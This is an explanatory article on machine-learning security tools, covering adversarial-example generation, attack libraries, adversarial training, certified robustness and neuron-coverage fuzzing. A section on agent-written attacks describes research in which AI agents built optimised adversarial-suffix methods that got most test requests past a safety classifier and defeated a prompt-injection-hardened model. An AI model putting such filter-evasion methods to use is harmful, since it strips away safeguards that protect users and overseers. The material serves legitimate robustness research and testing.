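# Security tools for machine-learning development: adversarial data generation, error analysis and detection of model extraction

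## What did software security have that machine learning lacked?

Security tools for machine-learning development are programs that search a model and the system around it for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Some run while developers are still building the model, and others run after its release and monitor what people send to it. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program by hand, but a machine-learning model is produced by a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such models label photographs, filter spam, read road signs and write text.

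Developers of ordinary software have used security tools for decades. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI developers could have them too. Their report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford and deals mostly with how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm. The suggestion about tools takes up a few lines of an appendix. What the suggestion would involve depends on what the existing tools do and what must be true of a program for them to work.

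### The tools that ordinary software has

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The largest public example is OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for open-source projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs. A project's developers write a fuzz target, a short function that passes arbitrary data to the part of the program they want to test. The service compiles the project and runs the target on a stored set of starting inputs and many variations of them. It also records how much of the code the inputs have reached. When an input triggers a fault, the service files a report that describes the crash, its severity and the range of code changes in which the bug appeared. The report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug.

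Since 2016 the service has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. Estimates of how long a bug survives before a fuzzer finds it vary widely. Shirai and colleagues cite one study with a median of 5 days and another with a median of 324 days. In both studies, developers fixed bugs quickly once they were detected, within a median of 5.3 days in the first and 2 days in the second.

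Much of this happens inside a build pipeline. Each time a developer submits a change, a server rebuilds the program and runs a stored collection of tests, and a failed test can block the change. Developers can add short fuzzing sessions to the same pipeline. Shirai and colleagues cite a study which found that 15 minutes is enough to uncover critical bugs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) covers about 1.12 million sessions in 878 projects. Many of the bugs already existed when a project joined OSS-Fuzz and were found early, while the share of code reached kept rising afterwards. Continued fuzzing then catches new bugs as developers introduce them.

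A vulnerability scanner works from a list of known weaknesses. It sends probes to a running server, or reads the version numbers of the libraries a program uses, and reports every match. It misses anything not on the list. An attacker can run a scanner as easily as an owner can, so owners also want to know when a stranger is scanning their systems.

Anomaly detection does that job. The detector builds a profile of normal behaviour, such as how many requests a customer sends and of what kind, and raises an alarm when it sees a departure from that profile. Its true positive rate is the share of hostile cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The false positive rate matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false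 positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), notes that detectors which themselves use machine learning need very low rates of both kinds of error, and that the effort to achieve both leaves them open to attack.

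### A parser that crashes and a classifier that misreads

FFmpeg is a library for reading and writing video, and nearly every large video service uses it. Researchers have fuzzed it for years by feeding it millions of random video files. In March 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found a bug in FFmpeg that is typical of file parsers, the parts of a program that interpret a file's contents. According to Anthropic's public record of the bug, *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a function that calculates a video's duration allocates one mebibyte of memory and then reads from a position it computes from the file. A malformed file can put that position 16 bytes past the end of the memory. AddressSanitizer, a checking tool that developers compile into a program, stopped the run at that read and reported its location as line 286 of dhav.c.

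The fix changed one condition a few lines further up. The new condition is mathematically the same as the old one, with its terms moved across the inequality sign. The old form most likely failed because adding 20 to a very large number overflowed the space the computer reserves for it. The fix came out on 11 June, two weeks after the report reached the project.

A program must never read memory outside the region it has set aside, whatever its input file contains. A machine can check that rule, so nobody had to debate whether a violation was a bug. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs of this type, found by an earlier model, and every one proved real. They also describe a flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer had missed for 16 years, because triggering it takes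 a single video frame cut into 65,536 slices, and real video uses a handful. If a fuzzer had produced such a frame, the crash would have revealed the bug.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The image classifier they were attacking then gave the wrong label they had chosen in advance in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The classifier didn't crash, did its arithmetic correctly and returned a valid label, so a memory checker would have reported no errors.

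Somebody has to know that the sign is a stop sign before they can call that output a fault. Testers use the term "test oracle" for the rule used to decide whether an output is right or wrong. In ordinary testing, the developer usually writes down the expected output for each input. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) explains that machine-learning systems lack these defined values. People build a classifier because they cannot write down the right answer for every image. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, found that companies usually pay labelling firms to supply the answers by hand, which is slow and can be expensive.

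There are partial ways round this. A tester can run several models on the same input and treat disagreement as suspicious, though models built separately may share the same error. Or the tester can demand that certain changes to an input leave the output alone. Zhang and colleagues give the standard form of that demand. Write h(x) for the model's label for input x, and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest change that an attack is allowed to make. The model is robust at x if

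h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x − x′‖ measures the distance between the two inputs. A machine can look for violations of this rule without knowing the right label. But the rule is silent about an x that the model got wrong to begin with, and if ε is too generous some of the changed inputs really will deserve a different label. Zhang and colleagues list false positives as rare in traditional testing and prevalent in machine-learning testing, and put the difference down to unreliable oracles. For comparison, Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz near zero.

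The classifier's fault has no line number either. It may come from the training data, the training code or the underlying software library, and problems in these can compound one another. Even when all the code is correct, the misreading results from the combined effect of weights that can number in the millions, none of which is wrong by itself. Code coverage, which fuzzers use to measure how much they have tested, is also much less informative here, because almost any image sends a neural network through the same lines of code. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead.

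Software repairs are also easier to check. Kilian and Ingram describe an AI agent, CodeMender, that now writes patches for memory faults that OSS-Fuzz finds. Before anyone proposes a patch to a project, the system checks that the program still compiles, that the crash is gone and that the existing tests still pass. Patches can still break things, but the change is small and the tests have known answers. The usual repair for the road-sign classifier is adversarial training, which means training it on altered images with correct labels. This can change every weight in the model, and therefore its answers on unaltered signs. NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the same trade-off for road signs and proposes a method that trains only on clean images to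 avoid it. A retrained model may also score better on average while misreading particular signs that the old one got right, so its overall test score does not show whether the repair broke anything.

Another complication is that an error by the model does not necessarily cause an error in the car's overall system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to hide a sign from the car. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although an attack worked every time against certain functions. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must therefore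 succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If it has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 independent moments, the sign stays hidden in only 12% of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of those moments gives it an 88% chance overall. Testing the classifier alone would rank the hiding attack higher, even though it is less likely to succeed against the full system.

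### The 2018 proposal

The appendix entry, under the heading "Security Tools", starts from the observation that software development tools have come to include testing, fuzzing, anomaly detection and other security functions. Brundage and colleagues then ask whether one could begin to imagine tools "to test and improve the security of AI components", and of the systems that contain them, during both development and deployment, so that they would be less open to attack. They make four suggestions:

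- "Automatic generation of adversarial data", which would do the work of a fuzzer.
- "Tools for analysing classification errors", which would help developers find the cause of a failure, as a crash report does.
- Automatic detection of attempts to extract a model remotely or to scan it for vulnerabilities. This is anomaly detection applied to a model's users, and the entry cites a 2017 paper by Kesarwani and colleagues on monitoring queries for signs of extraction.
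- "Automatic suggestions for improving model robustness", the counterpart of a patch. Here the entry cites Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who trace a model's prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it.

That is the whole entry. It contains no designs, and its authors offered the appendix as a starting point for other researchers. The main text of the report has a slightly different question: which tools, if any, should somebody develop and distribute so that testing AI systems for common security problems becomes standard? The answer depends partly on habits, because even a good tool won't make testing standard if nobody runs it.

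Brundage and colleagues anticipated some of the difficulties. In a neighbouring entry they ask what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, and how to weigh accuracy, robustness and cost against each other. Under formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended, they say that the properties people want from an AI system are often hard to specify in advance. This is close to the oracle problem, though they do not connect it with the tools. Some work already existed, and they mention CleverHans, an open-source library for testing models against attacks, and a 2017 competition in which teams attacked and defended image classifiers.

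### What the tools have to withstand

Three kinds of attack matter most for these tools. In the first, the attacker alters an input. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, like the stop sign with stickers. NIST traces such attacks back to spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In language models, a similar attack is prompt injection, where text placed in the model's input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions.

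An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. One way is poisoning, which means inserting or changing training examples. Poisoning can create a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model still passes ordinary tests. Many developers now start from a model someone else trained, and an attacker may plant a backdoor in that model's file without changing the training data.

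Model extraction is copying a model's function or parameters by querying it and using its answers. The attacker doesn't need the weights or the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that extraction threatens more than the owner's investment, because an attacker can study the copy offline, without the original's access controls and usage limits, and use it to prepare further attacks.

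How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's weights and calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The tests on commercial cars were black-box. Wang and colleagues prepared their stickers on publicly available models and hoped the effect would carry over to the cars. Black-box attacks are more realistic against a commercial product, but developers also test against white-box attackers to learn how bad the worst case is.

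An attacker may also know about the defence and design an attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. NIST describes a history of published defences that held against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. The FFmpeg patch has another advantage here, because the malformed file still won't work after an attacker has read the patch. If a detector flags 95% of hostile inputs in a test, that figure applies only to the attackers in the test. If none of them knew how the detector worked, its true positive rate could be far lower against one who does.

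## How do tools generate adversarial inputs, and does training on them help?

A fuzzer can find many bugs in a file parser by making random changes to its input, but random changes rarely fool an image classifier because the effects of small changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. Tools that generate adversarial data therefore calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. With white-box access, they can do this from the model itself, using the same calculus that developers use to train it.

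### Climbing the loss

Training depends on a loss function, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a model with weights θ does worse on an input x whose correct label is y. The developer keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large, while staying inside the perturbation budget ε:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

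Here δ is the change to the input, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one feature, which in an image is a single pixel value. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as the standard limit on ‖δ‖∞ for two common collections of photographs. Each pixel value can then change by at most about 3% of its range, which people hardly notice.

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced a very fast version of this search, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

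x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. The formula keeps only the signs, so it adds ε to a feature if raising that feature increases the loss, and subtracts ε if lowering it does.

Suppose a model with three features has weights (1, −2, 3), so its score is x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃, and it answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero. The input (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) really is a stop sign and scores 0.5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 lowers the score by decreasing the features with positive weights and increasing the one with the negative weight, which gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.0). The three changes lower the score by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so it falls to −0.1 and the label flips. No other change within the limit would lower the score further.

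For any linear model, the largest possible fall in the score is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and that sum grows with the number of features. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. If all the weights are the same size, pushing every feature in the worst direction moves the score 3,072 times as far as pushing one, while pushing them in random directions typically moves it only about 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072). Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. One network in their tests misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

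The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, though, and a single long step can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an experiment on a large image collection in which the error rate stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32. Sixteen times the budget bought the attacker almost nothing. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size α instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

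xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y))).

The clip operation moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to a distance of ε. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that repeated small steps give better results than one large step. Testers often repeat the climb from several random starting points, since a single climb can get stuck at a local maximum. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t instead takes steps that reduce the loss for t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this variant alongside the basic one.

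An attacker with only black-box access has no gradient to follow. They can prepare the attack on a similar model, as Wang and colleagues did with their traffic-sign stickers, or they can query the target. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can try a change, keep it if confidence in the right label drops, and repeat. Testing every pixel value separately would take more than 3,000 queries per step even for a tiny photograph, so practical methods change whole patches or sample a few directions at random. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the target already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, backing up whenever the label becomes correct. These searches tend to send long runs of near-identical queries, which a service's owner can look for. Carlini and colleagues say that search without gradients can break many published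 defences on its own, though white-box attacks often do better.

### Five libraries

Few developers write these attacks from scratch. CleverHans, the library that Brundage and colleagues mentioned in 2018, provides reference implementations of attacks and adversarial training. *cleverhans v0.1* (2016) explains that these are needed because, if every team codes its own attack, a good score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was badly written.

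Foolbox is a similar tool with more attacks, including some that need only the model's final label. It supports three of the main neural-network frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX) from one code base, so developers write each new attack only once. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, 2020) presents this as a way to avoid duplicated code. A tester can pass in a list of budgets and see at which one the model starts to fail, which is more informative than a pass or fail at a single ε.

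The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the broadest of the five. Besides altered inputs, it covers poisoned training data, model extraction and attacks that infer private facts about the training data. It accepts images, tables, audio and video, and works with models other than neural networks, such as decision trees.

Attacks on text need different methods because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. TextAttack builds each attack from four parts: a goal that defines success, a transformation that proposes edits such as swapping in a synonym, constraints that reject edits which change too much, and a search method that decides which edits to try next. A developer can replace one part without changing the others. Microsoft's Counterfit puts existing attack libraries behind a single command line, so a security team can run attacks on text, images or tables without learning each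 library. It includes practice targets, such as a credit-fraud model, but adds no major new attacks.

Only TextAttack had a new release in 2026, in August, and its developers still describe it as being at an "alpha" stage. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is less clear. Its latest version dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, which also counted nearly 28,000 downloads in a month, and Good First Issue's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page puts the last change to the code in December 2025. The other three look dormant:

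- Foolbox's latest version was still 3.3.4 at the start of December 2026, and PyUp dates that version to March 2024. Its developers list PyTorch 1.10.1, a release from 2021, as the version they test against.
- CleverHans had its last release in July 2021, by Snyk's *cleverhans* page. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked in September 2025, nobody had changed the code since April 2024.
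- Counterfit's code had not changed since October 2023 when Ecosyste.ms checked in March 2025.

The attack formulas are still valid, but the frameworks the libraries run on keep changing, and an attack that fails to run properly on a new model can make that model look robust. The libraries can also have security holes. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* page describes one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, up to and including version 1.20.1. One component loads model files unsafely during a robustness test, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the tester's machine.

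### When a weak attack passes for a strong defence

A defence can appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose the owner of the three-feature model adds a step that rounds every feature to one decimal place before scoring. A tiny change to any feature now leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method adds nothing to the input, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the tester records an attack success rate of 0%. But rounding doesn't change the adversarial input (0.3, 0.2, 0.0), which still scores −0.1, so the model is still vulnerable.

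In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many recent defences worked like this, usually without their designers intending it. Some defences put a step with no useful gradient in front of the model, and others added randomness that made each gradient misleading. The three researchers attacked the first kind by running the real defence forwards but calculating the gradient as if that step were a smooth one that did roughly the same thing. In the rounding example, they could leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient and would find the attack at once.

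Adversarial training can also make a model look more robust than it is if the attack used in training is too simple. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that models trained on single-step attacks held up better against white-box attackers than against black-box ones. White-box attackers can see the weights and can also use any black-box attack, so this result suggests a fault in the test. The models had learned to give misleading gradients near their training examples, and adding a random step before calculating the gradient exposed their vulnerability.

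Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. They say researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence enough for a paper, and tend to publish breaks of eight to thirteen at a time.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to standardise robustness testing. It combines white-box attacks, including two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, with a black-box attack that still works when the model's gradient is hidden. The tester doesn't tune anything, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Croce and Hein ran it on published defences, and almost all scored lower than their papers had reported.

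RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. The lowest entries on its main list are defences from respected conferences with robust accuracies of 0.26% and 0.28%, practically the same as no defence. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but more persistent attacks brought it down to 7.4%. MeanSparse, from 2024, would have ranked first with 75.28%, but it dropped to 73.10% and second place when testers combined PGD with the smooth-substitute technique from 2018. The maintainers therefore invite stronger attacks and rank entries by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. That figure is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better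 attack could still lower it.

Text attacks can make a model look weaker than it is. Image attacks limit the size of the change so that the picture stays recognisable, but text attacks rely on constraints that, if too loose, let through sentences with a different meaning. In one of TextAttack's own examples, automatic word-swapping turns the film director Peter Jackson into "pedro jackson". Its developers examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the edits often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints until human readers agreed that the meaning had survived, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, which means most of the apparent successes had depended on edits a careful reader would reject.

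### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the developer's:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where the average runs over the training examples. For each batch of images, the inner search uses PGD to find changes that do the most damage to the current model. The outer step then trains the model on those altered images, and the process repeats with the new weights. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made this the standard recipe in 2017.

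Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so adversarial training with ten steps per batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. "Fast is better than free" reduces this computation, and its RobustBench entry still reaches 43.21% robust accuracy, close to Madry and colleagues' 44.04%, though with lower ordinary accuracy and a smaller network.

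The figures below come from RobustBench as of April 2026. They are for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary and a robust network | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

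Training on attacks clearly helps against the attacks in this test. The early version lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than seven points, while the leading entry lowers it by about one. MixedNUTS even beats the undefended model on ordinary images, but it uses larger networks, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

The leading entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The team added 300 million synthetic images to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 but introduced no new kind of defence. Bartoldson (2024) released code that trains large versions of a standard image network on such data. The researchers first measured how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images, then used the results to decide how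 to allocate their computing resources. They found that earlier record-holders had used more computation than their robustness required.

The same measurements suggest that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Some of the shortfall may come from the test. The researchers showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like what their labels said. Even a budget of 8/255 apparently allows changes large enough to make a few images this small no longer match their labels, so models shouldn't be expected to reach 100%.

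Robust accuracy is still far below 90%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* describes a rise from 44% to 71% over six years, led by very large models from industrial labs with big computing budgets. No entry on RobustBench's main list dates from after 2024, possibly because researchers have moved on to language models or stopped submitting. Robust accuracy is also much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, RobustBench lists the leading entry at 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% ordinary accuracy.

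All these figures are for one kind of change, a small shift in every pixel value, and robustness to it need not carry over to other kinds. Besides the largest change to any feature, testers often measure the straight-line distance between two images, written ‖δ‖₂. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of that to move one pixel value by half its range, about sixteen times what the 8/255 rule allows. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a straight-line distance of about 1.74, far over the 0.5 limit. Each limit therefore permits many changes that the other forbids, and a model trained under one isn't trained on those changes. Rotating a photograph slightly, or putting stickers on a stop sign, exceeds both limits but leaves the picture clear to a person. A developer can train on several kinds of change at once, but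 each one adds computation, and an attacker can choose a kind that wasn't included.

### A proof for a small region

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a successful attack with a guarantee that none exists within a certain distance. The tool makes thousands of copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to the input barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change smaller than

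R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and R is a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. Since the tool estimates p from a finite sample, it uses a cautious lower value, and the guarantee holds with a confidence level that the tester chooses.

The guarantee covers every attack within R, including ones not yet invented, so hidden gradients don't matter. It doesn't ensure that the winning label is correct. It also doesn't cover the whole 8/255 budget, which allows straight-line distances of up to 1.74. Guaranteeing that distance with the same 99% vote would take three times as much noise, enough to hide most of the detail in a tiny photograph. The classifier has to be trained to work on noisy images, loses accuracy on ordinary ones, and needs thousands of runs for every answer.

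Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on a network's output that hold for every input within the budget. RobustBench lists one such model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, against 32.64% under AutoAttack. The true value must lie between those two numbers, and no other entry's robust accuracy is known nearly as precisely. The model's ordinary accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the leading entry.

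### Attacks written by AI agents

Standard attack suites miss weaknesses that a tailored attack would find, but tailoring an attack takes an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could write tailored attacks instead. They collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 cleaned-up ones from a Google self-study course. An agent received a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images. A defence counted as broken if the model's accuracy fell to less than half its usual level, so no person had to judge the result.

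In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real defences was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51, or 21%. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into the stages a human attacker would follow, which showed where the agent got stuck. It got 31 of the defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and made the single-step attack work on 13 and PGD on 11. The agents never found the right way around defences that hid their gradients. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

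By the conference version that July, Carlini and colleagues had an ensemble of agents that broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises, 75%, but only 13% of the real defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. All of these models are well over a year old, and current agents would very likely do better.

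A year later, in *Claudini* (2026), researchers from several European institutes and the MATS research programme gave an agent the more general job of inventing better attack algorithms for language models. These algorithms use gradients to search for a short string that makes a model produce a chosen output when added to a prompt. The agent, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods and their scores. In each of about 100 rounds, it wrote a new method, ran it under a fixed computing budget and read the result.

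One target was an OpenAI model that other systems use to filter dangerous requests. The best published method got 19 of 40 test requests past it, and the best of the agent's methods got 32 past. Some of the older methods had done almost perfectly on the single request used for development but much worse on new ones. The agent's methods did slightly worse in development but better on new requests.

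The other target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, bears more directly on adversarial training because its developers trained this language model to resist prompt injection. The agent developed its methods on three smaller, unrelated models, using a task that didn't involve prompt injection. Its best method then succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in every test, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The attacker needed the model's weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to a model that people can reach only through a company's interface.

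Most of the agent's progress came from recombining published ideas and adjusting their settings. When it started with only one earlier method, its best result on the development task was far worse (a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full collection), even though it could search the internet. A well-organised attack library is therefore useful to agents as well as to people, whether they are attacking or defending. *DarkLLM* (2026) automates a different part of the job. Its user describes the desired mistake in plain language, and a language model guides the generation of an altered image that causes it. The effects transfer between several vision models.

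*Claudini* argues that developers should treat an agent-run search like its own as the minimum test for any new defence. Nearly all the broken defences of the past decade had passed tests that their own designers chose, and an agent can now mount a persistent attack using only some computing time. Surviving such a search would still give only an upper limit on robustness, which would drop again with the next generation of agents.

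## Can fuzzing find faults in a neural network?

A gradient attack such as PGD looks for a failure close to one chosen input. A fuzzer explores more widely, trying to run as much of a program as it can, because a bug can survive for years in code that the tests never reach. Researchers began adapting fuzzing to neural networks in 2017 and had to find substitutes for two signals that a fuzzer gets from an ordinary program.

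### The loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a queue of valid inputs, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

1. Take an input from the queue.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping bits or repeating a section.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which parts of the code it reaches.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as evidence of a bug. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.

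The queue lets the fuzzer build on partial success. Suppose a parser accepts only files that begin with a particular four-byte marker, and it checks the bytes one at a time. Guessing all four bytes at once would take about 4 billion attempts. A fuzzer that varies one byte at a time needs about 256 attempts to get the first byte right. That input makes the parser run a new line of code, so the fuzzer adds it to the queue and moves on to the second byte. It matches the whole marker in about 1,000 attempts.

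Code coverage is not very informative for a neural network, and a wrong label doesn't cause a crash, so steps 3 and 4 need a different measure of coverage and a test oracle.

### Counting neurons

A neuron in a neural network is a small calculation that takes numbers from the previous layer and outputs one number, its activation. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set.

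Here is a toy network of four neurons, with activations scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Neuron | Input A | Input B | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With t = 0.5, input A covers neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. Input B adds neuron 2 and raises coverage to 75%, so a fuzzer would keep B. But the same two inputs give 100% coverage at t = 0.25 and 25% at t = 0.75. Coverage in real networks also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured eight networks on sets of 100 images. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

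Neuron coverage at least distinguishes between test sets with the same code coverage. In all 15 networks that Pei and colleagues tested, ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code. At a threshold of 0.75, the same inputs covered no more than about a third of the neurons in any network, and less than 2% in three large photo classifiers.

In 2018, Lei Ma and colleagues introduced DeepGauge, a set of finer measures. It records each neuron's lowest and highest activation over the training data. One measure divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If every neuron in the toy network ranged from 0 to 1 during training and k is 4, inputs A and B reach 7 of the 16 sections, or 44%. Another measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts the neurons that the tests push above their training maximum. Neuron boundary coverage also counts activations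 below the training minimum. Both measures are zero for A and B. Ma and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise most of their measures, which looked like evidence that coverage and faults are correlated.

### Deciding that an answer is wrong

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, uses disagreement as its oracle. The tester supplies several networks trained for the same task and a seed x that they all give the same label c. The tool picks one network, j, and changes x to increase

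Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in the label c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of a neuron n that no test has covered yet. The first two terms lower network j's confidence in the label while keeping the other networks' confidence high, and the third raises coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims. The search follows gradients, as an attack does, but the tester limits it to changes that could plausibly happen. It may darken a whole photograph, or cover parts of it with black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. With an Android app, it may only add entries to the file that lists the app's components and permissions, so the app keeps working.

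From 2,000 seeds for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. One driving network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right, into a guard rail, when the picture was slightly darker. Retraining on such inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong but doesn't show which. Training several large networks just to compare them is also expensive.

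DeepTest, from Yuchi Tian and colleagues in 2018, needs only one network. It uses metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, a self-driving network should steer in roughly the same direction when rain, fog or blur is added to a road scene. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest's search as greedy, combining image changes that increase neuron coverage. Tian and colleagues reported thousands of errors in three leading networks from a public self-driving competition.

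Checking that the steering stays roughly the same after an image is changed requires a tolerance. DeepTest sets it as a multiple of the network's usual steering error, and the tester chooses the multiple. A larger tolerance produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Some of the changes may also call for different steering. A road scene shifted sideways, for example, could mean that the car has drifted in its lane.

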